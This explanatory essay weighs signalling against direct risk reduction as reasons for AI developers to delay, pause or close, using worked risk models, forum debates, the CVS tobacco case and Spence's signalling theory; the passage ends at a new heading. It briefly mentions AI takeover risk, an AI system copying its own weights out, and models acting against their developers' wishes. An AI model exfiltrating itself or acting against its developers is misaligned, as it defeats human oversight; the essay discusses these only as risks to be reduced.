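# Signalling and direct risk reduction as reasons for costly safety actions by AI developers

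## What are the two justifications?

A costly safety action is a step for which an AI developer gives up revenue, lead time, staff effort or, at the extreme, its existence, for stated safety reasons. Examples include postponing the training of a new model, withholding a finished one and closing the company. The question arises mainly for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of their leaders say that AI could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or because developers lose control of it. OpenAI took a costly safety action in late September 2026, when it halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic took another on 30 November, when it postponed the training of its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic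 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Suppose one of these companies went much further, shutting down and publishing a warning that nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Supporters could defend the closure in two ways. They could say it directly makes a catastrophe less likely, because a large and skilled workforce stops building dangerous systems. Or they could say it convinces other people, such as a legislator who had dismissed talk of human extinction as marketing but reconsiders when she sees a company give up hundreds of billions of dollars over it. Either claim can be true without the other. The legislator may still have changed her mind even if rivals hire the whole workforce within a month. And if everyone attributes the closure to bad debts, it persuades nobody of the danger, but the engineers have still stopped work, at least for a while.

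The *direct effect* of an action is the change in risk that it would cause even if no outsider learned of it. The *signalling effect* is the change in risk that comes from what outsiders conclude on seeing it. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Joshua Clymer attributes both effects to one action. The paper is a rough playbook for Magma, an imaginary responsible developer, and one outcome it considers is "self-destruction", in which Magma slows down alone and lets its competitors overtake it. This frees resources for safety work and takes some pressure off the leaders, whether or not anyone believes Magma's reasons. Clymer argues that it also makes Magma's public warnings more credible because it is a costly signal, meaning an action that is informative because an insincere sender would lose more than it gained by taking it.

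### The audiences

Signalling works by influencing other people's decisions, so anyone who defends an action as a signal has to say who should conclude what from it. Advocates of a shutdown mostly have regulators and legislators in mind, because a law would bind the companies that did not stop as well as the one that did. The public matters partly as customers and partly because legislators listen to it. Rivals can follow the company's example, or ignore it and take the business it gives up. Investors can sell their shares or press the directors to reverse course. Anthropic's pool of investors grew sharply on 19 November 2026, when the company went public and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU.

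Unlike other audiences, staff know about most actions even if the company doesn't announce them. They also carry news between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though this is one executive's account of his own recruiting. He calls this pattern a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same influence.

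Foreign governments could see a halt at an American company as evidence of danger, or as a chance to catch up. One reason Amodei gives for rejecting a complete stop is that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first.

### Two tests and four actions

Two thought experiments help to separate the effects. The *secrecy test* is whether the action would be worth taking if it stayed secret, and the *belief test* is whether it would be worth taking if it changed nothing except beliefs. Very large actions, such as closing a famous company, can't be hidden. For the secrecy test, we can instead imagine that outsiders see the company close but attribute it to something mundane, such as a tax dispute.

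Let *D* be the reduction in risk from the direct effect, *S* the reduction from the signalling effect, and *C* the cost, measured as the risk reduction the company could have achieved with whatever it gave up. The action is worthwhile when *D* + *S* > *C*. It passes the secrecy test when *D* > *C* and the belief test when *S* > *C*. If *D* and *S* are 2 units each and *C* is 3, the action fails both tests but is still worth taking. *S* is negative when publicity increases risk, for example because a dramatic gesture turns powerful people against the cause. In that case, a company with good direct reasons for acting might do better to act quietly.

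One example of direct risk reduction is protecting model weights, the numbers that a system acquires in training and that determine how it operates. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Clymer wants developers to start protecting them early, both from thieves and from an AI system that copies itself out. He thinks partial progress helps too, because the situation is worse if terrorist groups can steal a dangerous model than if only the best-equipped states can. Weight security easily passes the secrecy test because it works even if nobody outside the company knows about it, and the company may well prefer to keep its security measures from potential thieves. It does poorly on the belief test, partly because weights are valuable property that a company would guard even if it had no fear of catastrophe.

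A quiet training delay fails the belief test because nobody except the company's staff knows about it. Whether it passes the secrecy test depends on what the company does with the time. Six weeks of repairs may make the model safer, but if the company does nothing, it releases the same model with the same faults six weeks later. The delay is a real sacrifice in either case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

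Amodei announced Anthropic's delay instead of keeping it quiet, which brings it close to an announced pause, although he says he opposes pausing AI development as such. The company moved pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, from November to January. By Mathur's account, it is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

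Most of that work would be worth doing even in secret. But Amodei published it beside an outline for AI legislation, and he presented the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". That is a signalling justification, and legislators are the obvious audience. The demonstration alone would justify giving up six weeks of lead only if the delay noticeably raised the chance of a law that binds every developer, or led a rival to delay too. But once a company has decided to delay because doing so directly reduces risk, announcing the delay has little further downside, so even a modest signalling effect justifies the publicity.

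Unlike the case for securing model weights, the case for shutting down an AI company with a public warning rests mostly on signalling. If the company closed over a tax dispute instead, only the direct effect would remain. Its safety researchers would still lose their jobs, and rivals might take over its work, staff and customers. Few people would probably give up a whole company for the risk reduction that was left. Those who favour a shutdown are mostly betting that it would change what other people believe.

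Whether closing would persuade others may depend on which company closes. One reader of Clymer's plan guessed that if OpenAI, then in the lead, closed and said that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, there was a 15 per cent chance that the major players would listen. The same reader expected the world to ignore a closure by Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. Clymer, however, thinks that a leading developer may gain a great deal by staying in the race, and that falling behind strengthens the case for quitting. If the reader is right, the companies that give up least by quitting may also have the least influence on outsiders when they do.

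### Direct gains and the "strong jolt"

The distinction came up, without these labels, in an online forum debate about whether Anthropic should leave the AI race. One participant asked how it could help, even slightly, if a single company dropped out, and worried that the company most open to criticism would leave while the most stubborn ones remained. Another replied that leaving would have two benefits. First, progress would slow because the company's engineers would no longer invent new algorithms or use its computing power to advance the best models, and this would give safety research time to mature and governments time to catch up. Second, the remaining companies would race less hard because they would have one fewer competitor.

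The easing of the race is a borderline case, but it makes more sense to count it as a direct effect. Rivals can relax only if they notice that a competitor has left, so strictly speaking the effect depends on what outsiders conclude. But they don't have to believe that the company left because of danger, and they would relax just as much if it had gone bankrupt.

The participant who listed these gains thought they were real but small, and concluded that pushing Anthropic to shut down was counterproductive. Someone else pointed out that engineers who joined another company would not slow anything. In a later reply, someone made what they considered an even stronger argument, that an exit would be a "strong jolt" with a good chance of alerting the world to the risk. People on course to become billionaires would have given that up out of fear of what they were building, and would be calling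 on the others to stop.

A sceptic doubted that a big company closing because its product was too dangerous would affect public debate more than the turmoil at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The writer of the "jolt" reply answered that boards dismiss executives all the time, and that OpenAI's board had explained so little that nobody could tell whether safety was a reason. The writer argued that such a closure would be far clearer, and knew of no precedent for one.

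Nobody in this exchange showed that the direct gains were larger than the pessimist had estimated. The "jolt" reply relied on a consideration outside that estimate, without disputing the estimate itself. Two people can agree about every direct effect of a shutdown and still disagree about whether a company should shut down.

### Dickens's argument for a shutdown

In June 2026, Michael Dickens developed the idea of a jolt into a fuller argument in *A frontier AI company should shut down*. He proposes that one of the frontier companies, no matter which, close and announce that it fears human extinction and does not know how to make AI safe. The usual objection is that someone else would build the same systems anyway. Dickens responds by asking whether the world would carry on unmoved after a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had called its own product horribly dangerous. He is answering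 an objection about direct effects with an argument about signals, and he does not show that rivals would be unable to build the systems.

Dickens has two more premises about signalling. The first is that governments would conclude that the company had meant what it said about extinction, and would take the risk seriously. The second is that rivals would see that coordination might be possible. By Dickens's count, at least three companies have said something like they might prefer to slow down but expect the others to press on recklessly. If they meant it, a competitor that stops weakens their excuse for continuing.

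He concedes that the shutdown by itself would "probably not" bring cooperation among the companies or sane regulation. But he thinks closing has better odds than racing ahead with a little safety research on the side, given that the companies themselves say competition does not let them slow down. This comparison mixes both kinds of premise, because it weighs the signalling effect of leaving against the direct effect of staying.

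Dickens uses premises purely about direct risk reduction when he discusses the costs of shutting down. He accepts that a company that shuts down does no safety research, but he thinks the loss is small because he believes the companies' research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Alternatively, a company could stop developing AI and spend its entire budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. He answers the objection that safety researchers need frontier models by saying that many kinds of research do not require them, that existing models leave plenty to study, and that the company could negotiate access to other developers' latest systems.

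The threat of investor lawsuits affects whether a company could shut down, not what a shutdown would signal or how much it would directly reduce risk. As Dickens understands it, Anthropic could lawfully close because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. He is less sure about OpenAI. He ends by challenging anyone who thinks a company should shut down under some conditions, but not now, to say what those conditions are and how we would know that the company would follow through. Amodei gives one such condition in a parenthesis in his November essay, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

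Almost all the benefits in Dickens's argument come from signalling. He does not claim that one company's exit would slow AI development much, and he uses his premises about direct effects mainly to argue that little would be lost by closing. Readers who think highly of the companies' safety research will think a lot would be lost, and those who expect the public to ignore the closure or mistake it for a business failure will doubt that the signal would do any good.

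Commenters on Dickens's essay addressed both justifications. Ozzie Gooen suggested that closing one of these companies might cost investors and employees a trillion dollars in lost value, even though the really risky work might be only part of what the company does. Aleksei Khvostov thought the emphasis on signalling was the strongest part of the essay, but asked whether the world needed "an exit from the company, or an exit from the race". Khvostov proposed a public freeze instead, in which the company would start no new frontier training runs, keep serving its existing models, and shift a large share of its resources into safety work. A freeze would keep much of a shutdown's direct effect and preserve the safety research, at a lower cost. It might send a weaker signal, because a company that still sells its models has given up less. JoshYou expected the signal to backfire by turning technology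 executives, AI researchers and pro-business politicians against AI safety, and thought Altman's dismissal had already soured the technology industry on it for a year or so.

### A reason of a different kind

The announcement Dickens drafts for his company gives a reason he does not use in his own argument, that "we don't want to be responsible for building the thing that kills us all". A person could say that sincerely even if they expected the closure to change nothing.

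One participant in the forum debate about Anthropic defended this position, arguing that it is wrong to build a machine that may well exterminate humanity, even if other people are building one. The participant offered an analogy: someone who learns that several parties are planning to murder Bob may not try to murder him first, even in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. An opponent instead compared the developer to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient, because the catastrophe may come anyway and a careful developer might lower the odds. The first participant replied that surgeons may not operate without the patient's consent.

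A duty of this sort doesn't depend on either test. It would still hold if *D* and *S* were both zero, or if leaving the race slightly raised the risk. The defender did appeal to consequences indirectly, arguing that people calculate badly in individual cases and so do better in the long run by following firm rules. But those are the consequences of having the rule, and they don't show how much risk changes when a particular company closes in a given year. The opponent doubted that ordinary rules about killing apply to a case so far outside the experience that produced them, and wanted to know how stopping would change the probability of extinction.

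## How much risk does one developer's sacrifice remove directly?

One company's exit can reduce risk directly by delaying dangerous systems and easing the race among the remaining companies, as participants in the forum debate about Anthropic pointed out. A company that pauses instead of closing can also use the time to improve its own models, for instance by fixing security holes or correcting training faults that lead a model to act against its developer's wishes.

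*Replacement* shrinks these gains, because rivals take over the work, staff, customers or computing power that the halting company gives up. AI companies can rent each other's chips, and participants in a 2026 forum discussion mentioned that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was already leasing computing power to competitors, including Anthropic. A company that closes also gives up its safety research, though less is lost if other companies hire the researchers and let them continue.

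Another worry is that pressure to stop would remove careful companies first, because the company most likely to give in to criticism is probably one of the more careful ones. Forum writers call this "evaporative cooling", after the way a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. Suppose three developers would build systems that carry risks of 15, 20 and 25 per cent. If the most careful developer leaves, the average risk rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent, even though the other two have changed nothing.

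The other developers might change as well. If Amodei is right that companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff, they would have one less example to copy. On the other hand, safety researchers who move to a less careful rival could make its models safer, though the engineers who move with them would speed up its development.

### A model of arrival times

Suppose three developers would reach some dangerous capability at times *T*₁ < *T*₂ < *T*₃, and that whoever gets there first determines whether a catastrophe happens. If the leader leaves, the capability first arrives at *T*₂ instead of *T*₁, a delay of at most *T*₂ − *T*₁. The delay is shorter if the second developer saves *a* months by taking on the leader's staff and computing power.

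Let *r* be the risk that each month of delay removes, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the risks that the leader's and the follower's systems would carry without any delay. The direct effect of the leader's exit is then

*D* = *r*(*T*₂ − *T*₁ − *a*) − (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

In a purely illustrative case, the leader is two months ahead of the follower, and each month of delay removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. The leader's system carries a 15 per cent risk and the follower's carries 20 per cent. If the leader exits and the follower gains nothing from its staff or chips, the delay removes 0.2 points of risk, but the change of leader adds 5. The total risk rises from 15 to 19.8 per cent.

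| Illustrative case | Delay (months) | Risk removed by delay (points) | Risk added by the change of leader (points) | Direct effect *D* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | −4.8 |
| Follower saves one month by replacement | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | −4.9 |
| Twelve-month gap | 12 | 1.2 | 5 | −3.8 |
| Each month removes 1 point | 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Twelve-month gap, each month removes 1 point | 12 | 12 | 5 | +7 |
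| Follower equally careful | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Follower more careful (13 per cent risk) | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | +2.2 |

When the gap is short and each month of delay removes little risk, whether the leader's exit raises or lowers risk depends almost entirely on the difference in care. In the starting example, the exit reduces risk only if the follower's system is less than 0.2 points riskier than the leader's. Replacement barely matters, because even a full two-month delay removes only 0.2 points. To outweigh a five-point difference in care, the gap would have to be more than 50 months, or each month would have to remove more than 2.5 points.

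The result also assumes that the first system alone determines whether there is a disaster. Suppose instead that, if the leader's system causes no disaster, the follower builds one two months later that carries its own 20 per cent risk. If the two risks are independent, and the leader's success does nothing to protect the world from the follower's system, the total risk is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32 per cent. If the leader leaves, the risk is 19.8 per cent, so its exit removes about 12 points of risk instead of adding 4.8.

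Reality probably lies between these two cases. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader should stay only if a safe first system has at least a 72 per cent chance of neutralising the danger from the follower's system. So anyone who argues that a careful company should stay in front has to explain how it would use its position to protect everyone else. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a responsible AI company, lists some possibilities. The leader might find a cheap way to make AI safe and share it, stay ahead of its competitors for good, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them itself. All of these are difficult, and some are alarming in themselves.

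The limit of *T*₂ − *T*₁ on the delay applies if the followers would progress just as fast without the leader. But a rival that steals the leader's models or imitates its methods will slow down when there is nothing new to copy, so the delay can be longer. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* discusses this possibility for China. If the American companies coordinate with each other and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, the Americans give up almost nothing by slowing down early.

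#### Pausing within the lead

A leading developer can pause without losing first place if the pause is shorter than its lead. Suppose it has a two-month lead, pauses for six weeks, and uses the time to cut its own system's risk from 15 to 14 per cent. Arriving later removes 0.15 percentage points of risk and the repairs remove 1, for a total of 1.15. If it pauses for three months instead, the follower arrives first, and the repairs don't help because the outcome depends on the follower's system.

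But the company can't know exactly how far behind its rivals are. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the gap is only one month. With a one-month gap, a six-week pause would let the follower take the lead and raise the risk by 4.9 points. Averaged over both possibilities, the pause raises the risk by 0.06 points, because the danger of being overtaken slightly outweighs the benefit. A pause close to the length of the lead is therefore worth much less than its best-case benefit suggests.

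#### When the second company leaves

Dickens wants one of the frontier companies to close, no matter which, but the direct effect depends heavily on which one does. If the second-placed developer closes, the first dangerous system arrives no later, but the leader's margin grows from *T*₂ − *T*₁ to *T*₃ − *T*₁. A careful leader could spend those extra months on safety without losing its place, while a careless one might not, and would have even less competition from more responsible developers.

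When the leader closes, the follower moves into first place with a lead of *T*₃ − *T*₂ over the next company. If it spends that time on safety, its system may carry less than the 20 per cent risk in the example. But first place may also be so valuable that the follower hurries to secure it.

### What a lead is worth

The most direct estimates come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in a response to an earlier essay by Amodei. He puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, at around 40 per cent. In a scenario he calls optimistic for Anthropic, where it has a three-month lead, he thinks the chance would still be high, perhaps around 20 per cent. He thinks the chance would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but he gives no figure and doesn't expect a lead that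 long.

These estimates imply a rough upper limit on how much risk each extra month of lead removes. A two-year lead is 21 months longer than a three-month one. Even if those 21 months reduced the risk from 20 per cent to zero, each would remove slightly less than one percentage point on average. If they halved the risk, each would remove about half a point, which is still five times the figure in the example above.

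But those are months that a careful company spends on safety while it is ahead. A month spent only waiting for the next company to catch up is probably worth less, and shutting down the leading company gains only that kind of month unless the follower decides to use the time well. We also can't subtract 20 from 40 to get the value of Anthropic's lead, because the 40 per cent covers many possible futures that differ in more than which company is ahead.

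A delay may also need to pass a threshold before it helps much, which an average would not show. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, he thinks alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) is probably solvable, but not in three months. If it takes years, an extra two months may achieve very little unless they add to a much longer slowdown. That would reduce the value of both the delay from one company's exit and a careful company's lead of a few months.

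The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* generally recommends saving the lead until AI systems can do most safety research themselves, because a month of their work could then achieve far more than a month of human work does now. A company that closes today gives up the chance to pause later, though that chance is only valuable if the company would take it. The plan assumes a leadership willing to slow down for several months, but the distillation says to expect much less reasonable behaviour from companies in practice. It also says that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a responsible leader follows the plan. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 per cent figure for a three-month lead, which suggests that all these numbers are very uncertain.

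The plan assumes that competitors would overtake the current leader within 1 to 12 months. Amodei has said that the top American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. None of these assumptions and impressions measures when a rival would reach a particular dangerous capability.

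Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task an AI system can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. By this measure, a rival two months behind the leader could handle tasks about 70 per cent as long, while a rival a year behind could handle tasks only an eighth as long. A two-month lead is therefore a modest advantage at any given moment, and it would also be a modest delay.

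### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

The same essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone. They think it would probably be good to slow AI development if that could be done effectively, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. They say one company could pause immediately, but this would only change who is in front and would not start the wider deliberation they think is missing.

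They want several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to check that the others have stopped. The agreement would have to say what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Checking would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expects that it would stop too if the checks existed and the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably stopped.

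In the model, this is a claim that *p*₂ is larger than *p*₁. Favaro and Clark don't estimate by how much, and every developer has an interest in thinking itself more careful than its rivals. The argument also applies best to the leading company. If Anthropic were second, its pause would not change which company led, and it would make it easier for the leader to slow down.

Many employees of other AI companies also believe that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading companies said so in a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the American government to support an international way of slowing AI development. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off cooperating. That description may not quite fit, because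 a company that would sincerely prefer to stop once its rivals had stopped is in what game theorists call an assurance game, where the main obstacle is a lack of trust. Reliable verification could be enough to solve an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties.

A forum post replying to Anthropic proposed that the company stop improving its models' capabilities for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders verify this. The writer thought Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies could not catch up much in that time. That seems plausible for companies that are far behind, but OpenAI and Google are the most likely to overtake Anthropic, and the writer was counting on public pressure to make them pause too. Without that pressure, a three-month pause could easily be longer than Anthropic's lead over them.

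The same writer also challenged the idea that it matters who is in front. If alignment is easy enough for a capable AI system to solve, whoever leads will use one to solve it, since even a reckless company doesn't want to lose control of its own AI. If alignment is very hard, Anthropic will fail along with everyone else. In both cases, *p*₂ − *p*₁ is close to zero and even a short delay is worth having. But care makes a difference if alignment is difficult yet achievable by a company that spends months on it and tests its work honestly. Whether Anthropic's argument succeeds depends largely on how much weight a person gives to this middle case.

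Critics of the proposal replied that a company can do this only once. They thought it would work better later, when researchers at more companies were worried, and that Anthropic could meanwhile use its growing market share to build relationships with governments and attract talented people. One critic doubted that anyone would feel safer now if Anthropic had stopped six months earlier.

In Clymer's "self-destruction", a developer gives up the lead but continues its safety research. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar step, "self immolation", in which the overtaken leader hands its safety work to whoever is in front. In the starting example, that work would have to reduce the follower's risk from 20 per cent to below 15.2 per cent for exiting to be the better choice. The distillation acknowledges that competitors might fail to apply what they receive, but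 warns that this is a convenient thing for a leading company to believe. It says chief executives would almost certainly refuse to take this step, but finds it quite plausible that, in hindsight, it will look like the obviously right choice.

### A measured case: CVS and tobacco

No frontier developer has closed over safety, so measurements of how much competitors make up for what a firm stops supplying have to come from other industries. On 3 September 2014, the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores. Its customers had plenty of other places to buy cigarettes. In national surveys from 2012 to 2014, 69 per cent of smokers who had recently bought cigarettes had made their last purchase at a convenience store or petrol station. In 2017, CVS was still the only one of the five largest American pharmacy chains that didn't sell tobacco, according to *The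 Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, studied whether smokers went elsewhere after CVS stopped selling tobacco. They used a panel of households that scan and report everything they buy, 8,952 of which had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped. Of these, 185 had bought them only at CVS, 453 at CVS and elsewhere, and 8,314 only elsewhere. The researchers followed the households for a year and counted a household as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months.

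After adjusting for income, previous purchases and other differences, they found that households that had bought only at CVS were 38 per cent more likely to stop than those that had never bought there (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 81 per cent). Households that had also used other shops were no more likely to stop. Customers who already had a second supplier therefore seem to have replaced almost all of what they had bought at CVS.

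The CVS-only households had bought an average of 13 packs in three months, against 30 for households that shopped only elsewhere, and occasional smokers are more likely to go six months without buying cigarettes anyway. Polinski and colleagues therefore also compared the change with the same season a year earlier. The share of CVS-only households that stopped buying cigarettes had risen from 17 to 27 per cent, while the share among all other buyers had stayed at 12 per cent. This supports the main result, although it rests on only 121 CVS-only households in one year and 94 in the other.

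For the population as a whole, the researchers compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 per cent of the retail market with the three states in their data that had no CVS stores, using 32 months of sales figures from before the change and 8 from after it. Purchases fell gradually below the expected level, by 0.14 packs per smoker in the first month, 0.28 in the second and so on. Over eight months, this added up to about 5 packs per smoker, or 95 million packs across the 13 states, which they put at 1 per cent of sales.

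That percentage is hard to reconcile with the number of packs. If 5 packs were 1 per cent of what a smoker bought in eight months, the average smoker would have bought about 500 packs, or roughly two a day, which is far more than the households in the panel reported buying. The true reduction may therefore be several per cent, or the pack count may be too high.

The results also call for caution because CVS paid for the study and employed all of its authors. When it stopped selling cigarettes, CVS also ran a large advertising campaign against smoking, so the results combine the effects of removing a seller and persuading smokers to quit. Sales changed gradually, which may fit persuasion better than lost access, since lost access would probably matter most in the first few weeks. The researchers also had data on purchases but not on smoking. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher who was not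 involved in the study, nevertheless told HuffPost (*CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives*) that it was "very strong evidence" that the decision had reduced smoking.

Later work found smaller and less consistent effects. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) used a national telephone survey to compare counties with many CVS stores and counties with none. Over two years, attempts to quit rose by 2.21 per cent in the counties with many stores (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 4.33). There was no significant effect in rural areas and no shift from daily to occasional smoking. Researchers who studied metropolitan areas found that occasional smokers cut down where CVS had a large share of the market, but found no significant change among daily smokers.

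The studies suggest that one company's exit from a market full of substitutes can have a small direct effect, concentrated among the least committed customers. An AI company's customers might behave similarly. But catastrophic risk depends less on how many customers stop using AI than on when someone first builds a dangerous system. A developer that closes also loses its whole business, whereas CVS gave up only one product line and reported rising earnings the following year, according to AJMC's *CVS taking tobacco from stores prompted quit attempts sales of cigarettes dropped*.

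The CVS comparison also leaves out the main danger in the model, which is that an AI developer's customers, staff and lead may pass to a less careful company. That can make the result worse than if the developer had stayed. The cigarettes at the petrol station were no deadlier than the ones CVS had sold, so even if smokers had replaced every pack they used to buy from CVS, the benefit would only have fallen to zero.

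## When does a costly action tell outsiders anything?

An AI developer that doesn't believe its own warning about catastrophe can issue it about as easily as one that does. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, and they give a sceptical legislator little reason to change her mind. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes a similar point about companies' ethical commitments, which work as signals only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than the ones that don't. Closing a company is expensive, but even a very expensive action may give outsiders no information.

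### Why expense is not enough

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence gave the standard explanation by asking how employers could identify productive workers before hiring them. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 units to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity, but each unit of it costs unproductive workers 1 in money and effort, and costs productive workers half as much.

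Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education raises a worker's wage by 1, so an unproductive worker won't get it if *y* is more than 1, while a productive worker will if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though they learned nothing useful.

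In game theory, the sender's *type* is the hidden trait that an observer tries to infer. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types act differently and none would gain by switching. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types act alike, so the observer learns nothing from what they do.

Pooling can be expensive. Suppose half the applicants are unproductive, and the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Both kinds of worker get the education because it leaves the unproductive ones with 1.1 after costs and the productive ones with 1.3, rather than 1 without it. The employer still can't tell them apart. Spence points out that this can happen even if education costs both groups the same, but in that case education could never distinguish them, whatever the employer required.

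For an AI developer, the type is whether it sincerely believes its work is dangerous. Let the *net cost* of a costly safety action be everything the company gives up, minus anything it gains from the action apart from being believed. The action separates the two types when

net cost to a sincere developer ≤ benefit of being believed < net cost to an insincere developer.

In Spence's example, the benefit of being believed is 1 and the two net costs are *y*/2 and *y*.

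A signal must cost different senders different amounts, but that difference alone is not enough. Spence imagines that education comes only in blocks of one or three units. One unit is too little to distinguish the productive workers and three are too expensive even for them, so nobody signals. AI developers might face the same gap if they could choose only between a short delay, which an insincere company could accept for publicity, and closing down, which even a sincere company might refuse. Khvostov's proposed freeze on new training runs might work as a signal because it falls between the two.

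In Spence's model, requiring more education than is needed to separate productive workers from the rest doesn't sort them any better and only makes the productive ones poorer. Similarly, a developer only needs to make a sacrifice that an insincere company would refuse, not the largest one it can. If a six-month pause would convince everyone, closing the company has to be justified by how much it directly reduces risk. Spence also notes that education may stop being a signal if it raises productivity so much that everyone buys it. Protecting model weights has the same problem, because insincere developers benefit from it too.

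### What a halt costs a sincere developer

A halt can satisfy the separating condition because a developer that thinks a catastrophe is more likely expects to lose less by halting. Suppose a company's future profits are worth 100 units if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. An insincere developer expects no catastrophe, so halting costs it 100 units. A sincere developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its expected loss from halting is only 80 units.

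That difference is small. If closing did not change the risk, it would separate the two types only when the benefit of being believed was at least 80 but less than 100. The difference becomes much larger if the sincere developer thinks closing would reduce the risk. Suppose it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 5,000 units, because it cares about people outside the company, and believes that closing would reduce the risk by one percentage point. It would then value that reduction at 50 units, which lowers its net cost from 80 to 30.

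| What the developer believes | Net cost of closing (units) |
|---|---|
| There is no danger | 100 |
| The risk is 20 per cent, and closing would not change it | 80 |
| The risk is 20 per cent, and closing would reduce it by one point | 30 |
| The risk is 20 per cent, and closing would increase it by one point | 130 |

The signal therefore depends heavily on a belief in the direct effect. The belief doesn't have to be true, because outsiders are trying to learn what the developer thinks, but they must expect a sincere developer to hold it. Favaro and Clark argue against pausing alone because less cautious developers could catch up, which puts Anthropic closer to the last row of the table. A sincere developer that holds this view loses more by closing than a cynic does. If being believed is worth 110 units, only the cynic would close. A company's decision to keep going is therefore weak evidence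 that it doesn't believe its own warnings.

Sincere and insincere developers may also want different things from being believed. A sincere developer mostly wants laws that bind everyone, or rivals that slow down too. An insincere one wants customers, a good reputation or lenient treatment from regulators, and it has to stay in business to enjoy them. It can still get all of these benefits after a short delay, but it loses nearly all of them if it closes permanently. Permanent closure is therefore unusually strong evidence of sincerity, unless the company was going to fail anyway.

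The audience also has to know how costly the action was. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report on AI and costly signals from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly addresses this problem. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official used to public projects running years late might not see a six-week delay as a sacrifice.

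### How much should one halt change an observer's mind?

In practice, observers can rarely be certain that no insincere company would take an action. They have to ask how much more likely a sincere company is to take it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular developer is sincere. She believes that a sincere developer would halt with probability 0.2 and an insincere one with probability 0.02. If the company halts, Bayes' rule gives

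P(sincere | halt) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.074 ≈ 0.81.

Her confidence rises from 30 to 81 per cent because a sincere developer is ten times as likely to halt as an insincere one. The rarity of halts makes no difference, since probabilities of 0.02 and 0.002 would give the same result. But if an insincere developer would halt with probability 0.1, perhaps because a halt is good publicity, her confidence rises only to 46 per cent. If both types are equally likely to halt, it stays at 30 per cent.

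The result also depends on the legislator's initial belief. If she thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that the company was sincere, she would raise her estimate to about 34 per cent and still think that the warnings were probably marketing.

If the company does not halt, the first legislator's confidence falls only from 30 to 26 per cent, because she expected even a sincere developer to usually continue. Critics who treat every month of continued development as proof of bad faith assume that a sincere company would almost certainly have stopped.

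### From the developer's belief to the danger itself

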